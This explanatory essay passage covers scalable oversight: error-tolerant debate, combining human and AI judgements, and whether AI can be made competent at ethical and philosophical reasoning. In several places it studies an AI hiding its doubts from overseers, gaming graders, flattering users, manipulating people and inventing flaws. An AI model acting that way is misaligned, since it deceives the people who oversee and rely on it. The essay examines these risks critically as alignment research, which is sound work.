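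In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving suggests a form of debate that could tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that judges are wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the judges' answers to up to 1% of all questions with any answers he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of judgements that might be mistaken.

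It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring judges' accuracy. Judges may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people ordinarily face, but debaters could steer every argument into that 1%. To avoid this, the developer could count only the questions that debaters raise, but would then have to assume that judges are 99% accurate on questions that may be very strange. Dai distrusted human judgement because of this kind of distributional shift.

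A commenter argued that if Bob can change the answers to 1% of all ordinary questions, he may be able to change the answer to every question relevant to Alice's claim. Suppose she argues that a drug is safe and has three independent trials to support her. Questions about those trials make up far less than 1% of all questions, so Bob can change the answers to all of them, and Alice loses even though she is right.

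The same commenter asked how anyone could know that 1% was the right figure when many questions have no answer key. One reply was that developers could sometimes pay for a more accurate answer, for instance by giving a team of experts more time. Another was that they could allow for more and more errors until the AI stopped making progress on useful work, then allow for slightly fewer. This gives the largest safety margin that still lets the AI make progress, but that margin may not be large enough.

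### Combining human and AI judgements

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining them could produce better judgements than either alone. Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind call this goal "human-AI complementarity" in an AI Alignment Forum post. An AI can help a person judge, or the two can judge separately, with a rule for choosing between their answers.

A developer could use an AI's judgement where the AI is confident and people's judgement elsewhere. Suppose the AI judges 100 answers. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 76 right. It is unsure about the other 20 and gets only 10 right, for a total of 86. People would get 80 of the 100 right, including 15 of the 20 that the AI is unsure about. Under this rule, the total would be 91. But the rule can't correct the four cases in which the AI is confidently wrong. It also fails if people and the AI struggle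 with the same cases, which is plausible because language models learn so much from human writing.

Elasky and colleagues note earlier findings that AI critics help people notice flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent flaws. UK AISI asks whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it without question. A person who always follows the AI adds nothing to its judgement, even if a company's records show that a human approved every decision.

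Discussion between people and AI has had little measurable benefit so far. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate and then discussed the question with two AI systems, each arguing for a different answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. These systems had to argue for an assigned answer, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that is free to give its honest opinion.

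### Which errors remain

The methods deal with different errors, so a developer could use several of them together.

| Method | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training overseers | Carelessness, overconfidence and familiar tricks | New forms of manipulation, and corruption by power |
| Short messages | Attacks that need a long or complex message | Shared mistakes about simple questions, and new mistakes from missing context |
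| Debate | False beliefs and lies that an opponent can expose | Biases that make a bad argument convincing, and flaws that neither side can find |
| Pooling judgements | Random, independent errors | Errors that most judges share |
| Combining people and AI | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors they share, and excessive trust in the AI |

Some protections conflict with each other. For example, debate works by giving judges more relevant information, while short messages protect them by giving them less. Christiano's picture game suggests a compromise, in which the debaters do most of the reasoning and the judge settles one tiny disagreement. This suits a dispute about pixels better than one about whether a life is worth living, where a fair verdict may depend on the full context.

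The experimental evidence also comes almost entirely from questions with known answers, such as whether a program works. Buhl and colleagues deliberately leave value judgements out of their argument. For a moral question, researchers could still test whether judges change their verdict when the debaters swap speaking order or present the same argument in a different style. A change would reveal a bias even if nobody knew the right answer, but the test would not detect a moral blind spot that all the judges shared.

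## AI that is good at ethical and philosophical reasoning

Debate and pooled judgements help most with questions whose answers someone can check, but most questions about values have no known answer to check against. Another remedy is to build AI that reasons well about values or helps people do so. Such an AI could recognise a bad moral argument even if its user found it convincing.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

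Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Examples include which beings can suffer, how to respond to a rival's threats, and whether morality is objective. He first thought of three ways in which AI might still go well, and other people later suggested two more:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
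2. People solve *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed, and build an AI that can do philosophy by itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulated people.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and they deliberate for thousands or millions of years.
5. AI systems accept correction from their users, enough users care about philosophy, and the AI keeps those users safe until they have solved the problems.

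The two later suggestions made Dai slightly more optimistic, but he still expected something to go wrong on every route. If each of the five routes had only a 10% chance of working, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one worked. But they are probably not independent, because intense competition between AI developers would make all five less likely to work.

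One reader thought the list might only reflect a lack of imagination, and gave a precedent from physics. Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because it seemed to contain an unavoidable inconsistency, but other physicists developed it into the most precise theory in physics without first resolving it. Dai replied that he had listed only the routes he and others could think of, and that if people keep looking for an easy route and don't find one, the problem is probably hard. Another reader suggested that rough answers might be enough for a fairly good future. Dai saw a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it.

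### Working out what philosophy is

Dai explained in an older post, *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, why solving metaphilosophy might be the most promising route. Programming in the answers would require people to foresee every philosophical problem an AI might meet. An AI could instead use human minds as a "black box", without its designers understanding how those minds do philosophy, but it is hard to test or repair something you don't understand. Dai's "white-box" alternative is to work out what doing philosophy consists of, write it down as an explicit procedure, and build an AI that follows it.

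The AI could then check whether an argument follows the procedure instead of whether people accept it, and a persuasive argument that broke the rules would fail. Dai's defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from honest discussion without such a standard.

Science already has a precise account of ideal prediction, called *Solomonoff induction*. To predict future observations from past ones, it considers every computer program that would have produced the past observations, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation. Dai has challenged people who consider philosophy a science to produce an equivalent for philosophy.

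Dai suggests some smaller tasks to start with. Researchers could look for what philosophical problems have in common, or try to formalise one part of philosophy. They could also study how people slowly make progress on questions they can barely state at first. He accepts that there may be no general method to find.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science that gains knowledge through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, AI that can do other sciences might be able to do philosophy too. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that automation depends on feedback, whether or not we call the subject a science, and moral philosophy provides very little feedback.

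People would also have to decide that a white-box AI's procedure was the right one. Philosophers disagree about methods as well as conclusions, and choosing between rival methods is itself a philosophical judgement. Dai's idea would therefore still require trust in a human verdict, but it would replace the many verdicts that people may have to give in a hurry with one that they could reach slowly and in public. Because so few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, Dai saw no strong evidence that it was beyond human ability, but he saw no progress either.

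### Assistants that map the arguments

A philosopher who now works full time on AI safety told Dai that they were more hopeful about corrigible assistants, which would have no philosophical views of their own to act on. Such an assistant could set out every position on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers on one small part of this task, and they make mistakes, so later philosophers can't fully rely on their work.

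Dai answered that the map grows exponentially and that nobody knows how much of it is needed. If every argument had five replies worth considering, there would be almost 10 million replies ten steps down, and reading one a minute during working hours would take about 80 years. The AI could choose which branches to follow, but that takes good philosophical judgement. People who have read the same arguments also reach different conclusions, and if technology is changing quickly, many will be tempted to let the AI decide.

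Dai's reply is less worrying for questions where a small part of the map is enough. In the discussion of the computer game, one case, the suffering creature, exposed a weakness in the principle about destroying unique things. An assistant good at finding such cases would help people even if it couldn't settle the question.

The plan also depends on how quickly AI improves at philosophy compared with technology. Shah was unsure that AI would widen the gap between them. He pointed out that philosophical writing is plentiful and easy to collect, while many scientific experiments are slow and produce little data. Dai replied that technology has even more writing to learn from, and experiments that expose mistakes, so developers can push AI much harder in technology without it going badly wrong. Shah agreed for cases where AI learns directly from such data.

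Dai has since warned that AI could slow philosophy down if it were better at inventing plausible arguments, or at persuading people that their own bad ideas were good, than at making real progress. The experiments on flattery give this warning some support, since participants often called an AI "objective" when it simply endorsed what they had done. Dai has also mentioned a reason for hope, which is that philosophy, unlike much of science, mostly doesn't have to wait for experimental results.

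### Whether competence comes by default

Any sufficiently capable AI might be good at philosophy without special effort. In a forum exchange, one participant put the chance of this at 30–40% for superintelligent AI, assuming intent alignment was already solved. They counted an AI as competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. They based the estimate on Dai's writings and on the results of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved on its predecessor much more in subjects such as calculus and chemistry than in writing, where answers are not clearly right or wrong. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 27% chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" within five years of human-level AI. Both figures are guesses, and the evidence from o1 is now old.

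The other participant distinguished weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence means reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test, such as whether a new AI would do something its users would regard as terrible if they were better informed. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including what morality is. The participant expected AI to have some weak competence by the time it approached strong superintelligence, because the skill is useful and developers can test it on simplified problems where they know the answers. They made no such prediction about strong competence, which an AI would need to spot the flaw in a persuasive moral argument.

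In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical knowledge, but he thinks they gained some because it gave them a general ability to reason, and AI might gain it the same way. He admits that reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, so an AI that started with the wrong moral intuitions could remain wrong.

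### Whether alignment training suppresses doubt

In December 2025, Dai described a conflict between aligning an AI and making it good at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether morality is objective, so a competent thinker should be unsure about both. If morality is objective, an AI may have a duty to follow it when people want something else. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, an AI's real values may differ from everyone else's. An AI that took these possibilities seriously could not be certain that serving people was right.

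Training an AI to be certain would therefore discourage good reasoning. Dai thought the AI might decide that there are no moral facts, since that view fits most easily with its role. It might accept uncertainty about ethics in general but avoid applying it to its own values. Or it might conclude that its certainty was unjustified and hide this from its overseers. Dai saw a similar conflict with corrigibility, because an AI that understood an important issue better than people did would have to accept corrections that were wrong. He had thought of the argument only recently and was unsure how much weight to give it.

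One commenter replied that the work could be divided among several AIs. One system could research philosophy without applying the results to itself, another could plan on behalf of people, and a third could follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure that this would avoid the conflict. The planning system would still have to decide what to do if the research implied that its users' goals were wrong.

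Another reader expected an aligned AI to acknowledge moral uncertainty, and asked whether alignment training pushes it toward certainty. Dai's argument depends heavily on the answer. Developers could train an AI to accept correction while being open about its doubts, much as a judge can apply a law while doubting that it is just. Uncertainty about its own reasoning would even give the AI a reason to let people check that reasoning. The conflict remains if training rewards expressions of confident loyalty, even by accident. Researchers could look for signs of this by giving a model the same argument about its own values and about another agent's, and checking whether it applies a different standard to itself.

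### Philosophy as people would do it

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents philosophy as a way of dealing with distributional shift. People learn a concept such as honesty from familiar cases and then have to extend it to unfamiliar ones. Philosophers often do this by comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases and revising either until they fit, a result they call *reflective equilibrium*. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, wants AI to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

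He calls this "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to do philosophy. For example, people who share the same basic values may extend them differently when deciding whether to use pigs in medical experiments. If our way of extending our values is particular to us, teaching it to an AI may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of human-like philosophy, since a superintelligence would know how people extend their ideas. His main concern is whether it would reason that way when making decisions. He also thinks researchers sometimes exaggerate how much philosophy alignment requires. An AI's concept of honesty only has to work in the situations the AI faces, and recognizing that killing everyone is wrong takes no subtle philosophy. Borderline cases often matter less, since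 someone who values life may have little reason to care whether a self-copying pattern in a computer counts as alive.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a philosophical question that could be catastrophic to get wrong. Advanced AI will be able to predict people's reactions far better than parents can predict their children's, so it will constantly have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. It may not be able to ask people, because the situation is too complex to explain or there isn't time. It may also foresee that people will give opposite answers depending on how it words the question. Many other difficult questions can wait until safe AI is available to help, but while people work on those questions, they will probably already be relying on AI that could manipulate them.

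Carlsmith suggests training AI on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially by people facing a real decision. Skilled philosophers could grade the AI's own reasoning, with help from methods such as debate. Researchers could also let AI systems reflect on their values in a contained setting and see what they conclude. They could inspect how the systems reason as well as what they say.

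In a comment on the essay, Dai doubted that these methods would be enough, because human examples and grades are slow and expensive to produce and there is nothing more reliable to check them against. He also warned that a superhuman AI could search for whatever the graders would approve. An AI might look competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy, and people might not notice until it was too late to pause. Dai later added that people might still manage to pause if the AI recognised that it was weak at philosophy and understood why that mattered.

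His last objection was that philosophers disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, copy the whole mix of traditions, or find a compromise, and he found none of these acceptable. In Carlsmith's defence, his standard is what people would endorse on reflection, so copying their present errors wouldn't meet it. But graders can only give their present judgements, so the training is least reliable on questions that need the most reflection.

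### Testing without agreed answers

It is hard to grade an AI's philosophical reasoning when experts disagree about the answers. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, there are proofs that every theory has some unattractive implication. A test that marked one theory as correct would measure whether the AI agreed with the test's author. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students at philosophy, but this is his impression, not a test result.

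Some of the skills used in ethical and philosophical reasoning can be tested with questions that have right answers. For example, an examiner can plant a logical error in an argument and see whether the AI finds it. Researchers could also detect unreliable verdicts by rewording a moral question and checking whether the AI's answer changes, as they could with human judges.

Developers could also train a model only on older texts and see whether it discovers arguments that philosophers found later. For instance, many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier showed that this definition has counterexamples. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know it. A model that found such a case by itself would show philosophical skill. The test would be harder to apply to ethics,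 where later philosophers may have changed their minds without getting closer to the truth.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, proposes that developers train several AI systems with different rules of reasoning, for example on how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. They would test these systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the one that did best. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Shulman said he expected AI to extend expert advice to subjects that people now leave to subjective judgement, including philosophy.

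His plan assumes that the rules that work best in science also work best in ethics. But if two AI systems forecast equally well and differ only in how much weight they give to fish suffering, no forecasting test can show which is right. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested also asking whether each system's rules seem plausible in themselves. (Forethought is the research organisation that published the essay by Bentham's Bulldog.) This suggestion is sensible, but it relies on human philosophical judgement again.

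Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder". Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce, though another reader saw no obvious reason to believe that. Even if each step had a 95% chance of preserving the ability to tell good arguments from persuasive ones, ten steps would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

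In an interview published by Forethought, Adelstein discussed the further danger that graders might reject moral conclusions simply because they seem weird. The ladder could then settle on mediocre values close to those of the first graders. He hopes that AI systems trained in different ways will converge on the truth. Their agreement would be some evidence that they had, though they may all have learned the same mistakes from human writing.

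### Postponing irreversible choices

If nobody can tell whether an AI's philosophical answers are right, people could postpone the decisions that depend on them. This proposal is called the "long reflection", and Dai thinks he got the idea from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. People would first use AI to make the world reasonably safe, then put off choices they couldn't undo, such as how to settle other star systems, until they had thought much harder about what was worth doing. Dai expects this to take at least a hundred years.

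Dai would also like AI development to pause now, before AI is as capable as people. A participant in a forum discussion thought a pause might be ten times as useful later, once AI could help with the unsolved problems. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would set a precedent and give researchers time to make the next AI systems better at philosophy. He agreed that if people will accept only one short pause, it isn't clear when it should happen.

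Pauses require cooperation between rivals who could gain by breaking the agreement. But the main objection to the long reflection is that people may not reason better just because they have more time, even if everyone cooperates. Dai raises this objection himself, noting that people strongly disagree about which arguments are good. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. People would also keep competing for moral status during the reflection. The outcome might depend on who set the rules of discussion, and people have no agreed way to choose them.

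A Forethought interview with Dai discusses whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions. Institutions could, for example, let several communities deliberate separately and keep their early conclusions open to revision. That would make it less likely that one bad argument would persuade everyone. It wouldn't correct an error that all the communities shared, and they would still have to decide together when they had reflected long enough to start settling space.
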